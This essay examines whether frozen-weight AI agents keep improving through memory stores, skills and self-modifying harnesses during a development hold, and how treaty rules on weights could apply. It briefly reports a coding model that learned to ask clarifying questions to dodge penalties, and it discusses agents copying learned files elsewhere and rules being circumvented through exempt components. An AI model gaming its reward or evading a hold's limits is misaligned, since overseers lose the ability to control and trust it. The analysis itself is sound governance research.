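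These studies predate or leave out the strongest models of late 2026. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment on 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but has no results yet. Each model will run in four harnesses under three conditions: with no skills, with skills chosen by a person, and with a skill library it has to search. Every combination will run both with and without memory of earlier successes. This should show whether skills still help an agent that remembers how it solved a problem, which most existing studies can't show. The benchmark has only four tasks so far, all in materials science and biology, so the first test will be narrow.

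### What alignment research has to offer

None of these experiments involved alignment research, so applying their results to it takes some judgement. The lie-detection team could get reliable feedback by testing a detector on known truths and lies, but it can't use that test to check whether the detector would catch a more capable model trying to hide a lie. No one can give the team the correct sequence of actions for an unsolved problem, so the kind of feedback that produced the largest gains in banking would be available mainly for routine jobs and for reproducing known results.

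SimSkill's critic is a closer match to research, because it found faults in an experiment's design without being given the answer. An alignment team could use critics in the same way. However, SUMO runs quickly and its output can show that a claim is false, while a claim about a model's hidden goals may have no comparable test. A critic that runs on the same model as the researcher may also miss the same errors.

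Experts could write skills for the team and review its most important files, which would probably help most with specialised methods that the model had seen little of in training. Much of the team's day-to-day work is programming, where human-supplied skills have brought smaller gains. People could review little of what agents would write under Plan A, so most of the store would resemble the self-written material in these studies more than the curated skills.

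The permitted models in Plan A would also be far stronger than any tested here. They might write better notes and recognise bad ones, or they might already know most of what the notes would contain. The existing results don't show which effect would be larger.

How similar the tasks are would depend on how the laboratory organised its research. A team that had to find a new approach every week would gain about as little from its notes as the banking agents did in their first round, when notes about other customers' problems made no measurable difference.

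## Whether the gains level off or compound over months

Most of the experiments described so far compare an agent's performance with and without a store. Parties to a hold would also need to know how the gain from a store changes over months and years. If it levels off, they could set an allowance for accumulation once and expect it to last. If it compounds, meaning that a larger store lets agents add useful knowledge faster, the agents will eventually exceed any fixed allowance.

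### Learning curves over hours and days

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents improve when given plenty of time and feedback. The benchmark, built at ByteDance, has 134 tasks that range from scientific data analysis and software engineering to formal proofs and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task. The agents had 12 hours per task. They could check their own work at any time and submit it to a hidden judge, which returned scores or a diagnosis. The table gives each agent's best score so far, averaged over all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

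| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

All five kept improving, but ever more slowly. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4, and 1.5 points between hours 8 and 12. The averages closely follow an S-shaped curve:

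S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time an agent takes to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. A rough fit to the Opus 4.8 scores in the table gives a ceiling of about 54 and a β close to 1. On that curve, the agent reaches about 94% of the ceiling by hour 12, and another 60 hours would add only two or three points.

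Longer runs had the same shape. Zhu and colleagues let four models work for 28 hours on 80 tasks, and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks. They also found that a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores up to hour 12 with a typical error of less than one point. Inspectors could use such forecasts, although predicting six months from a few days is a much larger extrapolation.

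Progress on single tasks is far less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one task, an agent had to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised it by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump came after the judge's feedback showed that one part of the analysis accounted for most of the missing points.

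A best score can also rise by luck, since more attempts give more chances of a good one. To test this, Zhu and colleagues compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to use the same 12 hours on 17 tasks. Agents that worked continuously, keeping their files and feedback, scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1. Accumulated work therefore added about 7 points over repeated attempts.

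These curves are limited evidence about a hold for two reasons. A best-so-far score can never fall, so it would hide any decay in the agent's notes or code. Every task starts afresh, so the curves show how progress slows within one project but not whether an agent would begin its next project at a higher level. Zhu and colleagues also caution that S_max describes the period they measured and may not be an absolute limit.

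One measured trend isn't levelling off. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, the gain in the first two hours doubled about every three months as new models came out. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. This acceleration came from new models, so a hold that froze the weights would remove its main source.

### Learning over a sequence of tasks

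*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether experience helps an agent with its next task. It arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics) from easy to hard, so that later tasks often needed skills practised in earlier ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill files. The baseline was the same agent with its history and skills erased before every task.

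Working in sequence raised the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16%. It helped in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, with the largest gains in healthcare. These are averages over whole sequences, so we can't tell from them whether the benefit was greater at task 100 than at task 20, which a test for compounding would need to measure.

The skill files may have contributed little. For two models in three fields, Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in context but could not write skills. Among tasks with valid answers, the average score was 0.469 without any history, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with both history and skills. Skills tended to help on tasks that required an exact answer or a fixed procedure. On open-ended tasks, agents usually did better with history alone, perhaps because their skills led them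 to follow earlier solutions too closely.

An agent can't keep six months of history in context, however. It could instead search its old records and retrieve a few, but in an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, a member of the team wrote that retrieval had done worse in preliminary tests than keeping the history in context. Skills may therefore matter more over long periods than they did over 100 tasks.

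According to the same comment, stronger models benefit more reliably from maintaining skills, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often, because it tended to write a new, narrow skill instead of combining related lessons. Yet Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score without history, gained the least from working in sequence (0.058, against 0.077 for GPT-4o and 0.098 for GPT-5.3-Codex, counting only tasks with valid answers). *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that moving to a stronger model did not consistently produce better skills. Stronger models may organise a library better but have less to gain from it.

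### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Agents can also improve the harness, the code that surrounds the model, and the weights rule would allow this. The laboratory in the lie-detection example keeps its harness fixed, so such improvements would add to anything its agents gained from their store.

The best-known experiment is by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version replaces proof with testing. It starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats the same cycle:

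- The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
- A separate model reads a record of a task that the agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
- The agent writes the improvement into its own code.
- The system tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 cycles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed frozen throughout, the agents solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real programming problems, up from 20% at the start. The agents had learned to edit specific passages instead of whole files, to attempt a problem several times, and to have a model choose the best attempt. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

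Two versions in the line leading to the best agent scored lower than their parents, but they stayed in the archive, so later versions could build on them. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues held fixed the agent that makes the changes, progress soon tapered off. When they kept only the newest version, one bad change made later improvement harder. Both variants finished with lower scores than the full system, which suggests that improved agents were better at producing further improvements, at least for a while.

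However, the 50% score roughly matched that of an open-source agent designed by humans, which had already solved 51% of the same 200 problems with the same model. The experiment therefore shows agents catching up with human engineers, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would go further. The better agents also tended to use more computing power per problem, so some of the gain came from extra attempts. The model that proposed improvements could also see the hidden tests for failed problems. The researchers found no sign that agents had memorised answers, but results on other models and tasks are better evidence of general improvement.

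Those results were good but uneven. The evolved harness raised the success rate from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, up from the original agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

Several systems have since built on this design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which versions to develop based on the success of all their descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that its evolved agent solved 57.0% of another set of SWE-bench problems when moved to GPT-5, matching the best human-designed agents.

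*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changed the evidence that agents see before editing themselves. Instead of seeing one failed attempt, an agent can compare its work on two tasks, or compare its own attempt with that of an agent from another lineage. This raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same frozen model, starting agent and testing budget. The 77.9% was therefore not the limit of what the model could do. When gains level off, it may only mean that one method has stopped finding improvements.

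| System and frozen model | Test | Start | End | New versions | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80 | About 2 weeks, $22,000 |
| Huxley, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 24 | 93 hours on 8 H100 chips |
| Mendel, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% | 24 | 96 hours on 8 H100 chips |
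| Huxley, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 24 | 44 hours on 8 H100 chips |
| Mendel, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% | 24 | 40 hours on 8 H100 chips |

The Mendel harnesses also transferred to another model and another benchmark. The one evolved on SWE-bench raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0%. The one evolved on Polyglot raised the original Qwen model from 16.7% to 26.7% on a sample from the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the Huxley harness lowered the score to 13.3%. The samples are small and Liu, Liu and colleagues did few repeated runs, so the drop may be due to chance, but the larger gains are harder to explain that way.

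The Darwin run lasted two weeks, the longest of any run in these studies. The six-month lie-detection project would last about 13 times as long, and the five-year pause in Plan A about 130 times as long. EdgeBench covers far more agent time in total, roughly 38,000 hours, but its agents did not share what they learned across runs. None of these studies tested anything like a thousand agents adding to one shared store for six months.

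### Whether improvement makes further improvement faster

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to propose changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite that procedure too, which makes it the most direct test of compounding. The underlying model again stayed frozen.

They first evolved agents for up to 100 cycles on two jobs: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The agents added a log of scores across versions and a memory of what had worked, though no one had asked for either. In one entry, an agent noted that one version judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, and suggested combining it with a more balanced one.

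The researchers then moved the evolved agents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept the improvement procedure fixed for 50 cycles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best agents had a median score of 0.0 with the original procedure and 0.63 with the evolved one. Moving only the improvement procedure gave almost the same result (0.62), so the agents had learned something general about how to improve. The size of the gap is misleading, though, because the original agent scored zero for failing to give its answer in the required format, and part of the gain came from fixing that.

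The evolved agents' large lead after 50 cycles nearly disappeared in a longer experiment. The researchers ran evolved and original agents on the grading job for 200 cycles, and this time both could keep changing their improvement procedures. The evolved agents reached 0.64 and the original ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The simplest reading of these results is that earlier experience helped agents reach roughly the same level sooner. That would matter in a short hold, but in a long one every laboratory would have time to reach the plateau, so its height would matter more. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that gains are harder to make at higher scores, so a small difference may still matter, but they also write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

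A fixed set of tests may also have held the agents back. Once an agent does well on every available task, its scores can't show which further changes help. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that develops the agents' evaluators along with the agents, which might remove this obstacle in fields where better evaluators are possible. *SIA* (2026) instead updates the model's weights once changes to the harness have stopped helping. A large update of that kind would breach the weights rule, so agents would have to find their next improvement elsewhere.

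### What makes a store decay

A store can lose value even as it grows, because some entries go out of date when a software package changes, a laboratory reorganises its data or a new experiment overturns an old finding. The benchmarks above can't measure how quickly this happens, because their tasks and tools stay the same throughout. A hold would slow the process for notes about a particular model's behaviour, which stay accurate while its weights are frozen. In ordinary development, a new model can make such notes obsolete within months.

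Other entries are wrong from the start. In one *Hyperagents* run, a change meant to make the paper reviewer less harsh led it to accept 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. The agent recorded and corrected the mistake because a test had exposed it. A false conclusion about lie detection might go unnoticed much longer, and other agents could build on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty change can persist in an agent's descendants. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a safeguard in AIDE², a system that keeps the changes it makes to itself only after a hidden evaluation.

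Good entries can also become harder to find as a store grows, as in the earlier tests of large, unpruned skill libraries. Narrow skills like those GPT-4o wrote make this worse, since each one adds another entry to search through but is rarely useful.

Finally, a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 the same files and tools with a context limit of either 200,000 or one million tokens. The agent with the larger context was 5.8 points ahead after 2 hours and still 4.4 points ahead after 12. Files and notes evidently didn't make up for the smaller context, although the gap narrowed slightly.

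Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others. A false or outdated entry needs replacing, which may take a new experiment, but an entry that agents fail to find is still there, and a better index could bring it back into use years later. An inspector who sees an agent's results level off therefore can't assume that they will stay level.

### The argument from human history

People a few thousand years ago had brains much like ours, but they could not build a computer or treat an infection with antibiotics. We can do these things mostly because of what people have since discovered, written down and taught, and the tools they have made. If people became so much more capable with nearly the same brains, a frozen model might do the same with a growing store of tools and knowledge.

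Researchers who design self-improving agents make a similar comparison. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe science as cumulative, with each discovery building on earlier ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add that people have also improved the tools and processes they use to make discoveries, which speeds up later progress. Printing and the microscope are examples. This history is the strongest reason to think that accumulation could compound, but it spans a far longer period than any experiment with agents.

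The comparison is limited because human knowledge came from billions of people with different experiences and ideas, while copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. Plan A would run billions of copies, so their number alone would not be a problem, but if one copy misses a mistake, many others probably will too.

People also had constant feedback from the world. Crops failed, bridges fell and patients died even when written knowledge said they wouldn't. Agents get quick feedback when they write software, but less when they study whether a future model would deceive its overseers. Sealed data centres would further limit their contact with the world.

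The most important difference is that learning changes the connections in a person's brain. A student who has spent ten years studying physics can use what she has learned without looking it up, whereas a frozen model has to read the physics textbook again for every task. The human brain is fixed only in the sense that its basic design is inherited, so human history depended partly on minds that changed as they learned.

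Models have also already absorbed a large part of what humanity has written, so a store cannot repeat most of the gains that literacy and libraries brought to people. It can add only what the model does not already know or cannot reliably recall. Given the historical argument, it is unreasonable to assume that a frozen learner must soon stop improving, but the argument is little help in predicting how far a model would get.

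### A simple model of growth and decay

The following model is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. Let K be the amount of useful knowledge in a store. Each month agents add some and lose some:

change in K per month = aK^φ − δK

Here a is how productive the agents are, and δ is the share of the store that loses its value each month. The exponent φ (phi) describes how much existing knowledge helps agents add more. If φ is 0, they add the same amount however much they already have. If φ is 1, doubling the store doubles what they add.

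Suppose φ = 0.5, a = 1 and δ = 0.1. Growth stops when additions equal losses, which happens at K = 100, since agents then add √100 = 10 and lose 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now suppose φ = 1, a = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. The store grows at a net rate of 0.2 per month and doubles about every 3.5 months without ever levelling off. If both stores start at K = 1, they develop as follows:

| Month | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
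| 6 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 26 | 11 |
| 24 | 53 | 122 |
| 60 | 91 | about 163,000 |

The store that will level off is the larger of the two for the first year and a half, so an inspector who compared their sizes after six months would worry about the wrong laboratory. The warning sign is in the growth rates: the store that will level off grows elevenfold in the first six months but only slightly more than doubles in the next six, while the other more than triples in both periods.

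The plateau also depends on the workforce. With φ = 0.5 it equals (a/δ)², so doubling the number of agents, each as productive as before, would raise it from 100 to 400. Halving the rate of decay would do the same. Under Plan A the number of copies could double every year. If a doubled with it, the first store would not level off, and K would eventually double every six months. Duplicated work would slow this growth, but a plateau measured with a fixed team could still be a poor guide to a hold in which computing power keeps growing.

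But growth can stop even when φ = 1. If retrieval errors make δ rise from 0.1 to 0.3 as the store grows from K = 0 to K = 100, the second store levels off at 100 too. K measures knowledge, not effective capability. A frozen model can do no better on a task than it does with the best item available, so the store may keep doubling long after the agents' success rates stop rising.

A laboratory could estimate φ by saving copies of its store at, say, days 30, 90 and 180. It would give each copy to an equal number of agents with the same model, harness and computing power, then measure how much useful knowledge each group added in a month of work on new problems. φ would be 0.5 if a store with four times the knowledge led to twice the additions, and 1 if it led to four times the additions. To estimate δ, the laboratory could stop agents from writing to one copy and retest its value each month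 on current work.

The laboratory would have to choose its measure of knowledge beforehand, because the estimate depends on that choice. It could, for example, count the hours of expert work that the store saves on a fixed range of tasks.

Existing studies provide only weak evidence on whether the gains level off or compound. The *EdgeBench* curve, when well below its ceiling, corresponds to φ = 1 − 1/β, which is less than 1 for any β and close to 0 for the rough Opus 4.8 fit. These values are evidence against compounding within a single task, but scores on one task are a poor measure of knowledge that agents could use on others. The *Hyperagents* experiments included a new task, on which progress was faster at first but the final score was similar. Neither study varied the size of a shared store while keeping everything else constant.

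For scale, the nonprofit METR tracks AI models' "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the models complete half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

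The similarity to the 3.5 months in the example results from the numbers chosen there and is not evidence that stores grow this fast. METR's trend comes from ordinary development, in which companies both train new models and improve harnesses. If the earlier guess of a two- to threefold total gain referred to time horizons, accumulation would be equal to roughly four to six months of that progress. A gain that compounded at METR's rate for two years would be about a hundredfold.

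## Where retrieval ends and continual learning begins

The agents described so far keep what they learn in files, which a frozen model must find and reread for every task. A laboratory could also train the model on those files. If the lie-detection team trained its model on the log of failures, the model might keep test questions out of its other data without looking up the note about day 12. Under the weights rule, the team can write and retrieve that note for years, but training on it changes the weights and could breach the hold. Treating retrieval and training differently is easiest to justify if they have different effects, or if people can control one much better than the other.

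### Three ways to train a model on its own experience

The simplest form of continual learning is periodic fine-tuning, in which a developer collects records of the model's work, trains the model on them and releases the new version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with its programming model, Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and checks that the new version hasn't become worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day. The reported gains from a trial with Composer 1.5 are modest. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

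Developers have good reasons to want continual learning. Real users provide feedback that is hard to simulate, and lessons stored in the weights take up no room in the context. A memory store helps only when retrieval finds the right item, and *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that retrieval may overlook experience that is only indirectly relevant. Even so, most agents rely on text files for lasting memory. It is often unclear what a model should learn from a session, and training on everything can damage abilities it already has.

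Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they load alongside the model. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while B and A with a width of 8 contain 64,000 in total. Developers can keep the adapter as a separate file or add it permanently to W.

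Cortex moves the benefit of a text into a small set of new weights. The model reads the text and writes questions that the text would help to answer. It answers them with the text in its context, and a copy of the model learns to give the same answers without the text. Zhang and colleagues added 50 facts one after another to a model with 14 billion parameters and found that it kept 88.9% of the texts' benefit and 99.8% of its performance on other questions. AlphaEdit, an existing method, kept 22.7% and 96.0%.

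Fifty facts is a small number for a laboratory that learns something every day. This kind of training is also limited by what the model can already do with the text. If the model fails even with the right note in its context, the copy has no better answers to imitate. Training on rewards, as Cursor does, is less limited, because a model can find better behaviour by trial and error, even if nobody has written it down.

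Some systems update weights while a task is still running. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter every five steps on text from the agent's current attempt. When an agent is stuck, training on its repeated actions can make it more likely to repeat them, so their method gives less weight to phrases that appeared in earlier updates. The method raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on the household tasks in ALFWorld from 50.7% to 55.7%, and Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on a set of programming problems from 57.8% to 62.7%.

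The method helped most when a model could already do a task but tended to lose its way. Wang and colleagues conclude that it mainly preserves competence and does little to teach new abilities. Because they reset the adapter after every task, an agent of this kind may change its weights many times an hour and be no more capable the next day. An agent with frozen weights may still improve for months if it has a good store.

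### What the two methods do with the same experience

Wang and colleagues also tested the same text both in context and as training data. During each ALFWorld task, Qwen3.5-9B wrote summaries of its progress. It succeeded 49.3% of the time with the summaries in its context, 50.7% with no summaries, and 54.3% when it trained on the summaries instead. The summaries in the context shared it with a growing record of the task, which may be why they didn't help.

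Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, using records of a scripted expert working in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science tasks. They divided the tasks into easy and hard types and trained adapters only on the easy ones. Agents with retrieval received the two most similar records at the start of each task. The table shows the success rates of Ministral 3-8B, one of the four small models they tested.

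| | ALFWorld, easy types | ALFWorld, hard types | ScienceWorld, easy types | ScienceWorld, hard types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with retrieval | 54.8% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Adapter without retrieval | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
| Adapter, with retrieval added later | 97.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Adapter trained to use retrieved records | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

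On ALFWorld, all four models did better with an adapter on the easy task types and better with retrieval on the hard ones. The comparison on hard tasks is biased towards retrieval, because the store contained expert records of those same task types and the adapters had trained on none of them. The results therefore do not establish that training produces narrow habits while retrieval generalises.

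In a separate, fairer comparison, Ferraz and colleagues gave the frozen Ministral model a store with records of easy task types only. It solved 11.5% of the hard ALFWorld tasks, against 34.4% for the adapter. On ScienceWorld the figures were 12.2% and 15.6%. The adapter therefore generalised better from roughly the same experience, at least in this model. The advantage of retrieval was that the agent could use records of a new task type as soon as someone added them.

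The best results came from combining the two methods. In the last row of the table, the model had trained on easy tasks with retrieved records in its context, so it learned to use such records. It could then use records of hard tasks it had never trained on. On ALFWorld, it even benefited from records of its own first attempts at the hard tasks, all of which had failed. But on ScienceWorld, its own records made it worse.

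*DuoMem* (2026) also reports that retrieval adds a lot to an adapter. Qwen3-4B-Instruct succeeded 42.1% of the time with an adapter trained on a stronger model's records, and 77.9% of the time when it also had a retrieved memory. The difference probably overstates the benefit of retrieval a little, since the researchers chose the adapter that worked best with the memory.

For a hold, these combinations may matter more than which of the two methods works better. A laboratory could train a model to use a store of records, either shortly before the hold or in a small run that the rules permit, and then add records for years without changing the weights. On the hard ALFWorld tasks, such training raised the success rate with retrieval from 47.5% to 88.5%. An allowance based on models without this training could therefore be much too small.

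### How well people can inspect and undo each kind of learning

Nobody can directly measure how full a model's weights are, though an inspector can measure the size of a store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) stresses this difference. Each new lesson changes weights that earlier lessons depend on, so too many updates make the model worse at what it learned before. In the survey's theoretical account, this interference dominates once there is too much experience for the available capacity, and a separate memory module can take in more than the main weights before that happens. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) likewise treats an adapter as a module whose capacity researchers need to measure.

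Even when a model is frozen, tasks that share a context can interfere with one another, according to the theoretical analysis in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026). The interference depends on the order of the tasks, is worse between similar tasks, and persists as the context gets longer. An agent can limit it by retrieving only a few items at a time, but may then leave out something it needs.

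Text has a clearer advantage over weights when people want to know what an agent has learned. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers caught the problem by monitoring the model's behaviour and then changed the reward. They could not have found the habit by reading the weights, but a reviewer could have spotted it if it had been written in a skill file.

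*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a LessWrong sequence on continual learning, describes the difference between retrieval and continual learning as a matter of degree. The post favors updates that people can read and that limit how far an agent can drift from the version its developer tested. Text files usually do both better than weight changes, although researchers can make some weight updates interpretable. The post also says text may be more dangerous in one respect, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in files can copy them elsewhere without stealing any weights. Notes can also help a different model, as happened with Mistral and Sonnet on the banking tasks, whereas an adapter normally works only with the model it was made for.

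Lessons in text are also easier to remove, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out. Suppose the lie-detection team updated the weights every night for 180 nights and then discovered that the lesson from day 12 was false. The team could return to the weights from day 11, but it would then have to repeat the later training without the mistake or lose everything the model had learned since.

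Keeping each lesson in its own adapter makes lessons easier to remove, but the agent has to choose the right adapter. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) reports poor choices on a set of competition mathematics problems, where three adapters accounted for about 72% of retrievals. In earlier tests, the most frequently retrieved of the three had brought no improvement, the second had helped with one problem, and the third had made results worse.

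### Text as a temporary change to the weights

There is also a mathematical argument that reading and learning differ little. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that adding text to a model's context has exactly the same effect on its output as a certain change to its weights.

Language models consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer first combines information from the words in the context, and a small network then multiplies the result by a table of weights, W. For a given word x, let A(x) be the output of the attention layer without a note and A(C, x) its output when the note C is in the context. In the simplest version of the theorem,

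W × A(C, x) = (W + ΔW) × A(x)

where

ΔW = W × [A(C, x) − A(x)] × A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖ is the length of A(x). The note doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the first equation. Its effect is now in ΔW, the smallest change to the weights that produces the same result.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the weight W and the attention layer's output are single numbers. W is 3, and for one word the attention layer gives 2 without the note and 4 with it. With the note, the result is 3 × 4 = 12. Without the note, W would have to be 6 to give the same result, so for this word, reading the note is equivalent to raising W from 3 to 6. For another word, the attention layer might give 1 without the note and 3 with it. The result with the note is then 3 × 3 = 9, and W would have to be 9 to match it without the note. The same note is therefore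 equivalent to a different weight change for each word.

The proof requires only that A(x) is not zero and that a layer of ordinary weights follows the layer that reads the context. A longer version covers stacked blocks with the shortcuts real models use to carry information past a layer. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a ten-layer model trained to find linear relationships in lists of numbers, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

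Other researchers have brought the result closer to the models people use. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended a simpler version of it to every position in the text and to a more realistic model design. They too tested it only on linear problems, and they considered one step of text generation at a time. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) reports tests on real language models. Gemma 3 with the calculated weight changes and no context generated the same tokens as the original model with the context.

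The equivalence is sound, but it doesn't show that a model learns from a note as it would from training, because the theorem holds even for a model with random weights, which would learn nothing useful from any note. Dherin and colleagues also express the effect of successive words as steps of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, but they point out that any series of weight changes can be written that way. In their linear problems, reading examples and training on them reduced errors similarly. However, *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) had already compared the two in LLaMA-7B, an ordinary language model, and found that they differed in how they changed its answers and in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples.

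The computer never calculates or stores the weight change ΔW, and the note's effect ends when it leaves the context. Because ΔW differs from word to word, Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed change can exactly reproduce a note's effect. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) approximates the effect by combining the changes for many sample words into one lasting change. In a similar test on a one-layer model, Dherin and colleagues found that the match improved as they used more samples, up to 100.

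If this equivalence made a stored note a breach of the weights rule, every customer who typed a question would breach it too. A supporter of the rule can reasonably reply that a hold concerns lasting changes, but a stored note also has a lasting effect in practice, since the agent can retrieve it whenever it's relevant. The theorem therefore undermines the claim that changes to weights have a kind of effect that text can't have. It doesn't weaken the practical reasons for the weights rule, because inspectors can still check whether a file of weights has changed.

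### Borderline cases under the two rules

The table applies both rules to six cases. Under the weights rule, "can breach" means that the rule covers that kind of change, although a particular agreement may allow small amounts of training. The last column shows what inspectors would have to test to apply the system rule.

| Case | What changes | Weights rule | System rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain document search | Which documents the model reads | No breach | Test the agent with the search running |
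| Self-written skills | Text and scripts | No breach | Test it with its current skills |
| Frozen model with a trained retriever | Weights of a separate, usually small model | No breach if the rule covers only the main model | Test it with the retriever and store |
| Trained prompt vectors or caches | Numbers that the model reads in place of words | Unclear | Test it with these loaded |
| Adapter trained on the agent's notes | Weights added to the model | Can breach | Test it with every adapter it can load |
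| Store used to train the next model | The weights of a new or updated model | Writing the store is no breach, but the training can be | Test the new model, and count the store in breakout time beforehand |

Training a retriever, such as the router in Memento-Skills, does not change the main model. If the rule exempted every separate model, a laboratory could gradually move more of the work into the "retriever", for example by having it write advice as well as select files. Limiting the size of exempt models would prevent this without banning ordinary search.

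Trained prompt vectors are harder to classify. A developer uses ordinary training methods to find a short series of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and places them before the user's text as though they were words. A trained cache is similar, but contains the kind of numbers the model would compute while reading a document. The main weights stay the same, so their fingerprint would still match the inspector's copy. The vectors in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* contained about 80,000 trained numbers for a Llama model, compared with 42 million for an adapter. However, each training step took 140 seconds with the vectors and 70 with the adapter, so the vectors did not necessarily take less compute to train.

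Article II of the draft treaty describes an AI's parameters broadly enough that they might include these vectors, but its exemption for prompting might also cover them, since the trained model's own parameters stay the same. The vectors should probably count as weights. Supporters of the weights rule can defend the exemption for notes on the grounds that people can read them, but that defense doesn't extend to a list of trained vectors, which nobody can read.

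An adapter adds weights, but if a laboratory keeps it in a separate file, the main model's fingerprint won't change. So inspectors would need fingerprints of every file of trained numbers that the system loads.

In the last case, the weights rule applies only at the end. Agents could write notes for five years without breaching it and leave excellent training data. If the hold then collapsed, a developer could start training on that data the same day.

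### Six months of nightly fine-tuning

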